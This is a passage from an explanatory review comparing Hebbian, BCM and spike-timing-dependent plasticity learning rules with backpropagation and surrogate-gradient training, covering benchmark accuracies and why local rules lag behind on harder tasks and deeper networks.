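| Network | Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, top-1 |
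|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftHebb's | SoftHebb | 80.4% (−6.6) | 55.9% (−7.6) | 26.1% (−32.8) |
| SoftHebb's | Backpropagation | 87.0% | 63.6% | 58.8% |
| FastHebb's | Soft winner-take-all | 55.2% (−29.5) | 21.0% (−36.5) | 4.8% (−51.9) |
| FastHebb's | Hebbian principal component analysis | 67.7% (−17.0) | 37.5% (−20.0) | 19.4% (−37.2) |
| FastHebb's | Backpropagation | 84.7% | 57.5% | 56.6% |

The FastHebb rows test that method harshly, because they leave out the round of supervised backpropagation that Lagani and colleagues run after the Hebbian stage. But neither rule, used alone, comes close to backpropagation on ImageNet.

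The backpropagation rows understate what gradient training can do, because both networks are small and their designers chose them to suit Hebbian rules. In the same experiments, backpropagation reached 76.0% on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network from 2015, which is 50 points above SoftHebb. Larger gradient-trained models passed 90% in 2021 using extra training images, so SoftHebb is more than 60 points behind the strongest models.

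Fatan Serj, Parraga and Otazu (2026), in *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy*, give the accuracy of a well-tuned ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as 93% to 95%, about 13 to 15 points above SoftHebb. Journé and colleagues list a 152-layer network from 2020 at 99.4%, 19 points above SoftHebb.

### A hard-competition network and its baseline

Nimmo and Mondragón (2025), in *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks*, report a Hebbian network that matches backpropagation on CIFAR-10. They kept SoftHebb's layer sizes and linear readout but switched to hard competition, in which only the most active filter at each position learns. They also replaced the Oja-like update with the BCM rule, which takes its name from Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro:

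Δw = η · x · y · (y − θ)

The threshold θ is a running average of the neuron's squared activity. If θ is 0.5, a response of 0.7 strengthens the active connections in proportion to 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.14, while a response of 0.3 weakens them in proportion to 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.06. A neuron that keeps responding strongly acquires a higher threshold, which limits how far its weights can grow. The network also uses lateral inhibition, a fixed filter that boosts activity at a position and dampens it around that position.

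This network averaged 75.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as backpropagation on the same architecture. Both averages cover five runs and the last ten of 20 passes through the training data. Averaging over passes puts backpropagation at a disadvantage, because its network had to learn all 5.9 million weights during those 20 passes, whereas the Hebbian filters were already finished and only the readout was still learning. On the final pass, backpropagation scored 76.9% and the Hebbian network 75.6%. Nimmo and Mondragón count this as a match because the difference was not statistically significant at their strict threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.035).

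The baseline is weak. With the same layer sizes, backpropagation reached 84.0% in Journé and colleagues' experiments and 87.0% in Hua and colleagues'. The hard-competition network is 8 to 11 points below those figures. When Nimmo and Mondragón reran SoftHebb, it also beat the baseline, with 79.5% on the final pass, although Journé and colleagues had found it 3.7 points below backpropagation. On STL-10, the baseline averaged 58.2%, compared with 74.5% in the earlier work.

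Short training explains at least part of the shortfall, and Nimmo and Mondragón acknowledge that longer training would favour backpropagation. The activation function may also contribute. Journé and colleagues found that the Triangle activation hurts backpropagation and used ReLU in their baseline instead. Nimmo and Mondragón describe a baseline with the same architecture as their Hebbian networks, which use Triangle.

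The network still clearly improves on earlier ones that use hard competition. The best of those with three convolutional layers had reached 64.6%. On MNIST, the new network scored 98.5% on the final pass, compared with 98.6% for backpropagation.

### Class networks without a separate readout

SoftHebb and the BCM network use labels only in the readout. Loverich's class networks, from November 2026, use labels in every layer and need no separate readout. Each neuron is assigned to one class from the start. The CIFAR-10 version has three convolutional layers, each with 128 filters per class. At every position in the image, the network keeps only the eight responses per class that are largest in absolute value.

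To classify an image, the network squares the surviving activities and averages them for each class within each layer. It then adds up the three layers' averages and chooses the class with the highest total. The same totals decide whether the network learns from a training image. If S₁ is the score of the correct class and S₂ the highest score among the wrong ones, the margin is

(S₁ − S₂) / (S₁ + S₂)

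The CIFAR-10 network requires a margin of at least 0.05. If a picture of a cat scores 2.2 for "cat" and 1.9 for "dog", the margin is 0.07 and the weights don't change. If the scores are 2.0 and 1.9, the answer is still right, but the margin is only 0.03, so the weights change.

When the network learns, the filters for the correct class get a sign of +1 and those for the strongest wrong class get −1. Each connection multiplies its input, its neuron's response and this sign. If the correct class is cat and the strongest wrong class is dog, an input of 2 and a response of 3 give +6 in a cat filter and −6 in a dog filter. The update combines this product with a running average of earlier ones and moves the weight by a fixed step in the direction of the result. A decay term like the one in Oja's rule limits the growth of the weights. The sign is a third factor because it depends on the label and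 on scores from the whole network. The method doesn't pass errors backward between layers or calculate gradients.

Over four runs, the networks averaged about 98.2% on MNIST and 80.7% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result equals SoftHebb's, but the class network has 55.7 million weights, more than nine times as many as SoftHebb. Loverich did not train the same networks by backpropagation, so the accuracy gap between the two methods on these networks is unknown. Loverich had also used the test images in earlier experiments, so the scores may be slightly optimistic.

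The CIFAR-10 result depends heavily on combining the layers. With the third layer's activities alone, accuracy falls from 80.7% to 72.0%. The second layer alone gives 32.6%, and the first gives 11.2%, barely better than guessing. On MNIST, the third layer alone reaches 98.1%.

### How much depends on the architecture

Hebbian rules are much more sensitive than backpropagation to the design of the network. Backpropagation's accuracy on CIFAR-10 differs by only 2.3 points between the two networks in the table above, while that of soft winner-take-all learning differs by 25 points. The soft winner-take-all update is very similar in both cases, but other details of the two training recipes differ, so the network may not account for all of the 25-point difference.

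Nimmo and Mondragón's experiments better separate the effect of the network from that of the learning rule. A plain hard-competition rule scored 59.7% on a narrow three-layer network with 0.39 million weights and 74.8% on SoftHebb's wider one. With the BCM rule and lateral inhibition, the best run reached 76.0%, so changing the network added about 15 points and the more elaborate learning rule about one.

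Journé and colleagues tried keeping the number of filters constant from layer to layer, doubling it and quadrupling it. Accuracy improved with depth only when the later layers were wide enough, and they used quadrupling for all their main results. If the filters stay the same size, quadrupling gives each new layer about 16 times as many weights as the one before. Based on the published layer sizes, the fifth layer of the ImageNet network alone has about 940 million weights. ResNet-50 has about 23 million in total, not counting its readout, and is far more accurate.

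The activation function has a similarly large effect. Journé and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 80.3% with Triangle, 79.1% with a version of Triangle that doesn't subtract the average, 70.7% with ReLU and 56.1% with tanh, an S-shaped function. They had tuned the other settings for Triangle, so some of the alternatives might do better if tuned separately.

SoftHebb loses little accuracy under a moderate change of architecture. In *Rethinking Hebbian Principle*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reran it on a network with 384, 768 and 1,536 filters and a connection that skips the last layer. It reached 78.9% on CIFAR-10 and 54.2% on CIFAR-100, one to two points below its published scores. Their own method scored 81.1% and 56.8% on that network, but it computes gradients inside each layer, so it is not a purely Hebbian rule.

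Adding Hebbian layers can lower a network's accuracy if its architecture is unsuitable. A fully connected SoftHebb network with one hidden layer scored 43.9% on CIFAR-10, against 55.7% for backpropagation, and a second Hebbian layer lowered the score to 32.9%. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) reports the same difficulty on combined sound and video, where standard Hebbian learning and a winner-take-all variant did not scale reliably to deeper networks and so could not be compared directly with the methods that did.

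### How much the readout contributes

A linear readout can reach high accuracy without any learned features. *Unsupervised representation learning with Hebbian synaptic and structural plasticity* (2024) reports that a linear classifier on raw pixels gets 91.3% on MNIST and 40.5% on CIFAR-10. Its Hebbian network reached 98.6% on MNIST, so the learned features added about seven points.

Random filters are a stricter baseline, because the network keeps the same architecture and a trained readout and lacks only the learned filters. Journé and colleagues made this comparison on several datasets. With a single convolutional layer on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 63.9% with random filters, 71.1% with SoftHebb and 72.4% with backpropagation. Ordinary hard competition reached 62.7%, which is worse than random filters. On STL-10, the full network scored 68.2% with random weights and 76.2% after Hebbian learning.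 On ImageNet, it scored 14.0% with random weights and 27.3% after Hebbian learning, so random filters with a trained readout reach about half of SoftHebb's accuracy there.

Fatan Serj and colleagues measured in more detail how much the readout contributes to accuracy, using their own four-layer network. It has fixed filters modelled on early vision, a memory module and feedback connections, and combines Hebbian learning with several other local rules. They trained it for 300 passes over the data. The table shows its scores and those of a conventional convolutional network with the same number of weights.

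| What learns | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the linear readout; all other weights stay random or fixed | 61.4% | 29.7% |
| Local rules, then classification by nearest class average | 78.3% | 45.9% |
| Local rules, with a linear readout trained by gradient descent | 80.1% | 47.6% |
| Conventional network of the same size, trained by backpropagation | 85.8% | 55.1% |

Local learning raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 18.7 points. The untrained network was already 51 points above chance, so its fixed structure and the readout account for nearly three-quarters of the final margin over chance. On CIFAR-100, learning contributed a larger share of the total.

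In the second row, simple averaging replaces the readout's gradient training. The program averages the feature vectors of the labelled training images in each class and assigns a new image to the class with the closest average. This lowers accuracy by less than two points on either dataset. Labels are still needed to name the classes, but gradient descent adds little once the features are good. The difference was similar in the first SoftHebb experiments on MNIST, where a single Hebbian layer reached 96.3% and adding a supervised second layer raised the score to 97.8%.

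Although the weights in these networks learn without labels, labels can also influence the feature extractor indirectly, through the choice of training and architecture settings. Fatan Serj and colleagues chose settings such as the batch size by checking the accuracy of a linear readout on held-out labelled images. Journé and colleagues used the same method to tune each SoftHebb layer in turn, choosing the learning rate, the sharpness of the competition, the filter size, the pooling and the activation function.

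## How accurate are spiking networks trained by spike-timing-dependent plasticity?

Spiking networks that learn by STDP score between about 83% and 99% on MNIST, depending on their size and whether they have convolutional layers. On CIFAR-10, a strong network whose features and classifier both learn by STDP reaches about 66%. That is 14 points below SoftHebb and almost 30 below the best spiking networks trained with surrogate gradients, which passed 95% in 2022.

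### The standard unsupervised network

*Unsupervised learning of digit recognition using spike-timing-dependent plasticity* (Diehl and Cook, 2015) describes the method that most later work starts from. Each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image drives one input neuron, which fires at random times with an average rate proportional to the pixel's brightness. The program shows each image for 350 milliseconds, then gives no input for 150 milliseconds so that voltages and traces can decay. The neurons for the brightest pixels fire about 64 times a second, or about 22 spikes each per image. If the learning neurons produce fewer than five spikes in response to an image, the program raises the input rates and shows it again.

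This way of turning images into spikes is called rate coding. *Edge Intelligence with Spiking Neural Networks* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as robust to noise but wasteful, because it needs many spikes to convey one number. Voltages in real neurons decay within 10 to 20 milliseconds. In 20 milliseconds even the brightest pixel fires only 1.3 times on average, so a single stray spike can distort the neuron's response. Diehl and Cook therefore slowed the decay to 100 milliseconds, which lets a neuron average over about six spikes from such a pixel, and accuracy rose greatly.

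Every input connects to every neuron in an excitatory layer, and only these connections learn. Each excitatory neuron is paired with an inhibitory neuron. When the excitatory neuron fires, it makes the inhibitory one fire, which suppresses all the other excitatory neurons. This lateral inhibition is a soft form of winner-take-all competition.

The weights change only when an excitatory neuron fires. In the main version of the rule,

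Δw = η · (x_pre − x_tar) · (w_max − w)^μ

where x_pre is the sender's trace, x_tar a fixed target for it, w_max the largest weight allowed, and μ a constant that sets how much the change shrinks as the weight nears its maximum. The trace rises by 1 at each input spike. If the target is 0.4 and an input's trace stands at 0.6 when the neuron fires, the connection strengthens in proportion to 0.2. An input that has been silent has a trace of zero, so its connection weakens in proportion to 0.4. Unlike classical STDP, this rule weakens a connection when its input contributed too little, and over many images the neuron's weights come to look like a blurred picture of one digit.

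Without a further mechanism, a few neurons would win every image. Diehl and Cook therefore raise a neuron's firing threshold a little each time it fires and let the increase decay slowly. Neurons that win often then need more input to win again, so others can learn.

The program uses labels only after training. With the weights and thresholds fixed, it shows the network the training images once more and assigns each neuron to the digit that makes it fire most. To classify a new image, it averages the firing rates of the neurons assigned to each digit and picks the digit with the highest average, without a trained readout.

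| Excitatory neurons | Learned weights | MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78,400 | 82.9% |
| 400 | 313,600 | 87.0% |
| 1,600 | 1.25 million | 91.9% |
| 6,400 | 5.0 million | 95.0% |

These scores are low for the number of weights. A linear classifier on raw pixels scores 91.3% with fewer than 8,000 weights, and the STDP network needs about 1,600 neurons to beat that score. The fully connected network that Spyra and Dzwinel trained by backpropagation had about 1.8 million weights and reached 98.2%. Diehl and Cook did not train their own network by backpropagation, so there is no matched comparison. The STDP network does use labels far more sparingly than the other two.

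Training is also slow in simulated time. The largest network was trained on 15 passes through the training set, which take more than five days at half a second per image.

Diehl and Cook tried four versions of the STDP rule, including one that responds to triplets of spikes, and all four gave similar accuracy. Competition and adaptive thresholds evidently matter more than the exact shape of the timing window. They compared the network to clustering methods that store typical examples, and predicted that adding neurons would stop improving accuracy at around 95% to 97%. The prediction has held up so far. *An Energy Efficient STDP-Based SNN Architecture With On-Chip Learning* (2022) reports 96% for a simulated network with 6,144 excitatory neurons and a simpler rule that uses spike times instead of rates. The same method reached 93% on a chip with 384 neurons, while Diehl and Cook needed more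 than 1,600 neurons for that accuracy.

### Convolutional layers that learn by STDP

Convolutional layers can recognize a stroke learned in one corner of an image when it appears in another, which a neuron that stores whole digits can't do. Researchers have adapted STDP to train these layers. Instead of rate coding, the networks usually use a code in which each neuron fires at most once per image and stronger activity means an earlier spike. With times scaled from 0 to 1, a pixel of brightness 0.9 fires at 0.1 and a pixel of brightness 0.2 fires at 0.8.

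STDP suits this code because it strengthens inputs that arrive before the receiving neuron fires. In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features through Spike Timing Dependent Plasticity*, Masquelier and Thorpe (2007) report that when a neuron is repeatedly shown similar patterns, high weights concentrate on the inputs that consistently fire early, and the neuron fires progressively sooner. In their network, which imitates part of the visual system, neurons trained on natural images became selective for distinctive parts of objects.

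In a convolutional version, the filters compete for each image. The first neuron to fire inhibits the others, and only its filter learns. Adaptive thresholds again stop a few filters from always winning. As in SoftHebb, pooling follows each layer, and the layers learn one after another. According to Caviglia and colleagues, Kheradpisheh and colleagues built the first network with several convolutional layers of this kind. Kheradpisheh's 2018 paper reported 98.4% accuracy on MNIST.

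That score depends partly on a readout that was not trained by STDP. Convolutional networks of this type pass their features to an external classifier, such as a support vector machine, which finds the boundaries that best separate labelled classes. Compared with the linear classifier on raw pixels, the STDP layers may add only about seven of the 98.4 points. *Paired Competing Neurons Improving STDP Supervised Local Learning In Spiking Neural Networks* (Goupy, Tirilly and Bilasco, 2023) points out that external classifiers also weaken the practical case for STDP, because they can't run on a neuromorphic chip, a processor built for spikes.

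Training one layer at a time also prevents the network from using its upper layers until the lower ones are trained. Thiele, Bichler and Dupret (2018), in *Event-Based, Timescale Invariant Unsupervised Online Deep Learning With STDP*, avoided this with a network that trains all its convolutional layers simultaneously on a continuous stream of events and can classify approximately while it is still learning.

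Caviglia and colleagues conclude that STDP-trained networks work well only up to roughly five layers, and that beyond two or three layers they depend on residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it to a later layer. They also conclude that STDP-trained networks are still much less accurate on CIFAR-10 than networks trained with surrogate gradients.

### Supervised STDP in the classification layer

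To keep the whole network spiking, several groups have replaced the external classifier with an output layer that learns by STDP and uses the label as a third factor. Each output neuron belongs to a class, and the network's answer is the class of the first one to fire. The simplest rule, reward-modulated STDP, applies the normal update if the answer is correct and reverses it otherwise, so the label affects the direction of a weight change but not its size.

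S2-STDP, which Goupy and colleagues introduced in the 2023 paper, sets both. It gives every output neuron a desired firing time, based on the layer's average firing time T for that image. With C classes and a spacing g,

desired time = T − g·(C − 1)/C for the correct class

desired time = T + g/C for every other class

Training multiplies each STDP update by the neuron's error, which is its actual firing time minus its desired firing time. With ten classes, an average firing time of 0.6 and g = 0.2, the correct neuron should fire at 0.42 and the others at 0.62. If the correct neuron fires at 0.50, its error is +0.08, so STDP strengthens the inputs that came before its spike and weakens those that came after, and the neuron fires earlier next time. If a wrong neuron fires at 0.55, its error is −0.07, so the update is reversed and the neuron fires later.

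An earlier rule, SSTDP, only updates neurons that fire on the wrong side of their desired times, so a wrong-class neuron firing at 0.65 would learn nothing. Goupy and colleagues found that this leaves most of the training data unused. In the first pass over MNIST, the average neuron updated its weights on about half the images, and this soon fell to 9%. Wrong-class updates are also more frequent than correct-class ones, which pushed the average firing time to 0.98, close to the end of the window, where neurons have little room to signal differences. S2-STDP steers every neuron to an exact time, which keeps all of them learning and spreads out their spikes.

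If a class has only one neuron, that neuron still has to represent every way a member of the class can look. Paired Competing Neurons, from the same paper, gives each class two neurons that inhibit each other. One learns to specialise in images of its class and the other in images of all other classes. *Neuronal Competition Groups with Supervised STDP for Spike-Based Classification* (Goupy, Tirilly and Bilasco, 2024) extends the idea to five neurons per class, so that several can learn different patterns from the same class.

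Competition alone didn't produce this variety. In each group, one neuron won nearly all the images of its class, and the others learned mostly from other classes. Raising a frequent winner's threshold, as Diehl and Cook do, would spread out the learning but would also distort the answer, because a neuron with a high threshold fires late even when its class is correct. Goupy and colleagues therefore give each neuron a fixed threshold for deciding the answer and a second threshold that applies only while the neuron trains on its own class. The second threshold rises when the neuron wins and falls when another neuron in its group wins. With four competing neurons and a step of 0.4, the winner's threshold rises by 0.3 and each of the others falls by 0.1, though never below the fixed value. A fifth neuron in each group is reserved for images of other classes.

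The classifier was tested on two sets of learned features, one from a single convolutional layer trained by STDP and the other from SoftHebb's three layers. SoftHebb's layers don't use spikes, so their outputs were converted to spike times. The scores are averages over ten training runs.

| Features | Classification layer | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One STDP layer | Reward-modulated STDP, 20 neurons per class | 97.5% | 82.2% | 65.9% | 34.8% |
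| One STDP layer | S2-STDP, 1 neuron per class | 97.7% | 85.9% | 61.1% | 29.4% |
| One STDP layer | S2-STDP, competition groups of 5 | 98.9% | 88.7% | 66.4% | 35.9% |
| Three SoftHebb layers | S2-STDP, 1 neuron per class | 98.8% | 90.6% | 76.9% | 49.2% |
| Three SoftHebb layers | S2-STDP, competition groups of 5 | 99.2% | 91.9% | 79.6% | 53.5% |

On CIFAR-10, competition groups raise accuracy by about five points with STDP features and by fewer than three with SoftHebb features. Switching from STDP to SoftHebb features adds 13 points with the same classifier. STDP networks therefore do poorly on photographs mostly because of their features, although the STDP network in this comparison also has only one layer and 6,272 features, while the SoftHebb network has three layers and 24,576 features.

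The spiking classification layer loses little accuracy compared with a linear readout. SoftHebb with its usual linear readout got 80.3% on CIFAR-10, less than a point above the spiking layer with competition groups. On CIFAR-100, Hua and colleagues' rerun of SoftHebb reached 55.9%, and the spiking layer reached 53.5%. The spiking layer needs five times as many weights as the linear readout to reach these accuracies.

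Most of the benefit of grouping competing neurons came from the second threshold. On CIFAR-10 with STDP features, five competing neurons without regulation scored 62.6%, only 1.5 points more than a single neuron. The two-threshold scheme raised this to 65.5%, and reserving the fifth neuron for other classes raised it to 66.4%. When Goupy and colleagues used one adaptive threshold for both training and prediction, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with SoftHebb features fell from 91.3% to 85.2% and varied widely between runs.

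### Learning from agreement between spike trains

Another line of work drops exact timing. Bej, Sahad and colleagues (2025), in *Spike Agreement Dependent Plasticity*, change a weight according to how well the sending and receiving neurons' spike trains match over a whole presentation. They measure the match with Cohen's κ, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_observed − p_chance) / (1 − p_chance)

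If two neurons each fire in four of ten time steps, and three of those steps coincide, they are both firing or both silent in eight steps, so their observed agreement is 0.8. Two unrelated neurons with the same firing rates would agree with probability 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. That gives κ = (0.8 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.58, and the weight rises. The correction for chance matters because two unrelated neurons that rarely fire still agree in almost every time step. Since κ does not depend on which neuron fired first, the rule, known as SADP, is closer to a Hebbian rule than to STDP.

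With 400 learned features and ten time steps per image, SADP reached 91.1% on MNIST and 78.7% on Fashion-MNIST. Bej and colleagues compare this with 12.9% and 10.7% for classical STDP, which is barely better than guessing. STDP can do much better than that baseline, since Diehl and Cook got 87.0% on MNIST with 400 neurons and no trained classifier. Bej and colleagues built their baseline with *BindsNET*, a Python library for spiking networks, and mention no lateral inhibition or adaptive thresholds in it. *BindsNET* also includes a slightly simplified version of Diehl and Cook's network.

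The 91.1% accuracy depends on a readout with a hidden layer of 256 neurons, trained with labels by gradient descent for 50 passes. It is still no better than that of the linear classifier on raw pixels, so there is no sign that the SADP features helped on MNIST. Accuracy also depended on the input code. When each pixel fired only once, accuracy fell to 53.3% with the simplest version of SADP but was 88.9% with a version that had a smoother update curve.

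*Building Supervision into Hebbian Plasticity through Spike Agreement* (Lakshmi, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2026) adds labels to the rule. Its network has 256 hidden neurons and one output neuron per class, and the output neuron that spikes most gives the answer. During training, the output layer learns from the difference between its spikes and a target pattern in which the correct neuron fires at every step and the others stay silent. Each hidden neuron then computes κ, a measure of agreement between its spike train and that of the correct output neuron. Connections from its active inputs strengthen if κ is positive and weaken if it is negative. The hidden layer needs only the correct neuron's spike train from the output layer, not an error signal for each weight. To tolerate delays, the program averages κ over a range of time shifts between the two trains.

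On raw pixels, this network scored 86.5% on MNIST, 76.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 29.9% on CIFAR-10. Reward-modulated STDP on the same network scored 62.8%, 53.3% and 28.4%. Lakshmi and colleagues chose the best of six settings for each rule by its accuracy on the test images, so both sets of figures are slightly optimistic. Supervision seems to have helped little. The network's 86.5% on MNIST is about what Diehl and Cook's unsupervised networks reached at a similar size, and its CIFAR-10 score is more than ten points below that of a linear classifier on raw pixels.

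Lakshmi and colleagues also report 99.1% on MNIST, 90.8% on Fashion-MNIST and 70.5% on CIFAR-10. The inputs were 256 features from a convolutional network that backpropagation had already trained on the same labelled images. These scores show that the rule can build a classifier on features that already separate the classes, so they are comparable to other results from pretrained feature extractors. The rule beat STDP by a wide margin on MNIST, but the STDP baseline was weak. It reached only 77.7% with these features, while S2-STDP reached 98.8% with SoftHebb features learned without labels.

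### The distance to surrogate-gradient training

Most of these papers use different networks, input codes and readouts, which makes their scores hard to compare. Caviglia and colleagues built NeuroTrain to compare learning rules for spiking networks under the same conditions. It separates datasets, networks and learning rules, so a program can run every compatible combination.

The first campaign covered eight datasets and three types of small network: fully connected, recurrent (with connections that feed activity back into the same layer) and convolutional. Each experiment ran for 20 passes over the data. An automatic search tried ten combinations of settings for each experiment, and the campaign took about 850 GPU hours. Caviglia and colleagues present the accuracy chart as a demonstration, not a ranking, and keep current scores in the project's online repository.

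Surrogate gradients and local rules can train the same network in this design, which allows a direct comparison of their accuracy, but the comparison has limits. The convolutional network has only two convolutional layers, with 12 and 32 filters. It is far narrower than SoftHebb's, and Hebbian rules lose much of their accuracy in narrow networks. Its small size also limits surrogate gradients, which get their best results in much deeper networks. Ten trials are few for rules with many interacting settings. Some rules can't run on some of the networks, and e-prop, which combines eligibility traces with an error signal, uses its own recurrent network in place of the deeper ones. Caviglia and colleagues acknowledge that a shared set-up may not show every rule at its best and that some of their implementations could be improved.

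Outside the benchmark, networks trained with surrogate gradients score much higher than any STDP result. Zheng and colleagues reached 93.2% on CIFAR-10 in 2021 with a deep spiking network and a normalisation method designed for spikes. Spikformer, a spiking version of the transformer architecture used in chatbots, reached 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and 78.2% on CIFAR-100 in 2022. The competition groups on STDP features score 29 and 42 points lower, respectively, but the comparison is not matched because Spikformer is a far larger and deeper network. Goupy and colleagues write that a "huge gap" in accuracy remains between local and global methods.

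Still photographs may not be the fairest test for rules that learn from timing, because a program has to add the timing artificially. Event cameras and models of the inner ear produce spikes directly. An event camera sends a signal from a pixel whenever its brightness changes, so it records only what moves. The easiest of the standard event datasets is N-MNIST, a set of MNIST digits recorded by a moving event camera. Lakshmi and colleagues list an earlier STDP result of 98.7% on it, close to the 99.2% reached in 2018 by SLAYER, a method that sends errors back through time. They also list 92.7% for a spiking network trained by backpropagation, but that is a weak baseline given SLAYER's score.

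Most results on harder event data come from networks trained with gradient methods. DVS-CIFAR10 consists of event-camera recordings of CIFAR-10 images moving across a screen. Surrogate-gradient networks scored 67.8% on it in 2021 and 83% in 2022. Spikformer reached 98.3% on DVS Gesture, which has 11 types of hand and arm movement. The Spiking Heidelberg Digits are recordings of people saying the digits in English and German, converted to spikes on 700 channels by a model of the inner ear. A 2023 network that learned both the delays and the weights of its connections sorted these recordings into 20 classes with 95.1% accuracy. Goupy, Bej and Lakshmi and their colleagues all tested their rules on still images, so we can't tell from their results whether learning from spike timing does better when the timing carries information.

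## Why do purely local rules fall behind on harder tasks and deeper networks?

SoftHebb is 0.1 percentage points behind backpropagation on MNIST and about 33 points behind on ImageNet. The gap grows partly because a two-factor rule responds only to patterns in its inputs, and on harder tasks the strongest patterns are less likely to separate the classes. In a deep network, the lower layers also get no information about which features the upper layers need. Researchers disagree about whether the shortfall comes from locality itself or from what the local rules optimise.

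### What Oja's rule converges to

For a neuron whose inputs average zero, Oja's update, averaged over many inputs, becomes

Δw = η · (C·w − S·w)

where C is, as before, the matrix of average input products and S is the neuron's average squared response. C has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it only stretches a vector. The stretching factor λᵢ for direction i equals the variance of the data along that direction. If aᵢ is the component of the weight vector along direction i, the update splits into one equation per direction:

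Δaᵢ = η · (λᵢ − S) · aᵢ

S is the same in every equation, so the component with the largest variance, λ₁, grows relative to the others. The ratio of any other component to it changes by a fraction of about η·(λᵢ − λ₁) per step, which is negative, so the ratio decays towards zero. Since the rule also keeps the weight vector's length near one, the vector turns towards the direction of greatest variance unless it starts exactly perpendicular to that direction.

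*Hebbian Inspecificity in the Oja Model* (2008) explains this more intuitively. Each input turns the weight vector towards itself, and turns it more when the neuron responds more strongly. Inputs near the vector's current direction therefore have more effect, which favours the direction where the data are most spread out.

Chou and Wang (2019), in *ODE-Inspired Analysis for the Biological Version of Oja's Rule*, proved how fast Oja's rule finds the direction of greatest variance. The number of inputs needed depends mainly on the gap between the two largest variances and grows at most logarithmically with the number of input neurons. No method that takes inputs one at a time could do much better. However, the direction that Oja's rule finds so efficiently may be useless for classification.

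### When the largest variance has nothing to do with the label

Suppose a neuron has to tell cats from dogs using two inputs. One is the brightness of the photograph, which has a variance of 9 and is unrelated to the animal. The other is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, so its variance is 1 if the two animals are equally common.

Both weights start at 0.71, so the weight vector has length one. At a learning rate of 0.001, the class weight shrinks relative to the brightness weight by about 0.8% per photograph. After 1,000 photographs, apart from random fluctuations, the class weight is about one three-thousandth of the brightness weight. The neuron now measures brightness, so a readout that gets only this response can do no better than chance.

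Gradient descent moves the same weights in the opposite directions. If the target is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, the average gradient of half the squared error is 9 × 0.71 = 6.4 for the brightness weight and 0.71 − 1 = −0.29 for the class weight. Descent therefore lowers the brightness weight to 0 and raises the class weight to 1, where the output always matches the target.

Adding neurons can keep the layer from losing the class feature. Under Hebbian principal component analysis, a second neuron would learn the direction with the next-largest variance, which here is the class feature. The layer loses the class only when it has no more neurons than there are nuisance directions with larger variance. Rescaling the inputs to give every direction the same variance would also remove the advantage of brightness, but the rule would then have no preferred direction.

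The choice of features matters little on easy datasets. Illing (2021) tested random features in networks with one hidden layer in the doctoral thesis *Biologically plausible unsupervised learning in shallow and deep neural networks*. When each neuron received only a small patch of the image, random features came close to supervised backpropagation on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. A small gap to backpropagation on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a Hebbian rule has learned anything useful.

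*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a network that used Oja's rule while learning several tasks in sequence performed just as well with its Hebbian weights frozen at their random starting values. The paper's explanation is that stable Hebbian rules converge to the principal components, which need not separate the classes, and that with enough neurons any varied set of directions works equally well. This does not hold for all Hebbian rules. BCM and winner-take-all learning respond to other statistics, and SoftHebb's filters beat random ones by seven points on CIFAR-10 even with a single layer.

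Local rules fall behind less when earlier training has already made the classes easier to distinguish. In *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, an Oja-type rule learned from fixed sound and video features extracted by other networks. For the same amount of information about the task, its representations kept less information about the input than those of sparse networks trained with backpropagation, although accuracy fell slightly on some datasets.

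### Parity, where correlations carry no signal

In the cat and dog example, a single input contained the class feature, but in parity no single input does. The parity task has two inputs, each +1 or −1, and the label is their product.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Label | Input 1 × label | Input 2 × label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
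| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Average** | | | **0** | **0** |

When the label is the product of two inputs, each 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common, a rule that strengthens each connection according to the product of its input and the label gets an average signal of zero for both inputs. Oja's rule, which doesn't use the label, does no better because the inputs have equal variance and are uncorrelated. No method that learns from the inputs alone can succeed here, whether it is local or not. The four combinations are equally common whatever rule sets the label, so the inputs can't show whether the label depends on their product or, for example, only on the first input.

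Backpropagation gets a signal because hidden neurons are inactive for some inputs. A ReLU neuron with weights 1 and 0.5 is active only in the first two rows of the table. If the network's output is still near zero and this neuron's output weight is positive, gradient descent changes each input weight in proportion to the average of input × label over those two rows. The two products cancel for the first input but are both +1 for the second, so the second weight rises. As it approaches 1, the neuron comes to respond only when both inputs are +1. A second neuron can learn to respond when both are −1, and together they cover every case with a positive label.

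cybertronai's *Experiment exp_hebbian* (2026), an entry in a software project's experiment log, illustrates this with 20 inputs, three of which determine the label. Plain Hebbian learning, Oja's rule and BCM each trained a hidden layer, and a label-trained layer on top gave the answer. The best of 27 runs reached 56%, within the range that guessing produces on 200 test cases, while the log lists 100% for backpropagation. Some runs at the higher learning rate overflowed numerically, so they reveal little about the rules, and the four-row table is the stronger argument.

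A linear classifier on raw pixels gets about 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so individual pixels carry some information about the class, unlike individual bits in parity. But many features that distinguish objects depend on combinations of inputs, and a rule that follows pairwise correlations finds such features only by chance.

### Credit assignment

The credit assignment problem is working out how much each weight deep inside a network contributed to the final error. In Baldi and Sadowski's analogy for its scale, if a synapse were the size of a fist, the tennis racket it helps to control would be 1,000 miles away.

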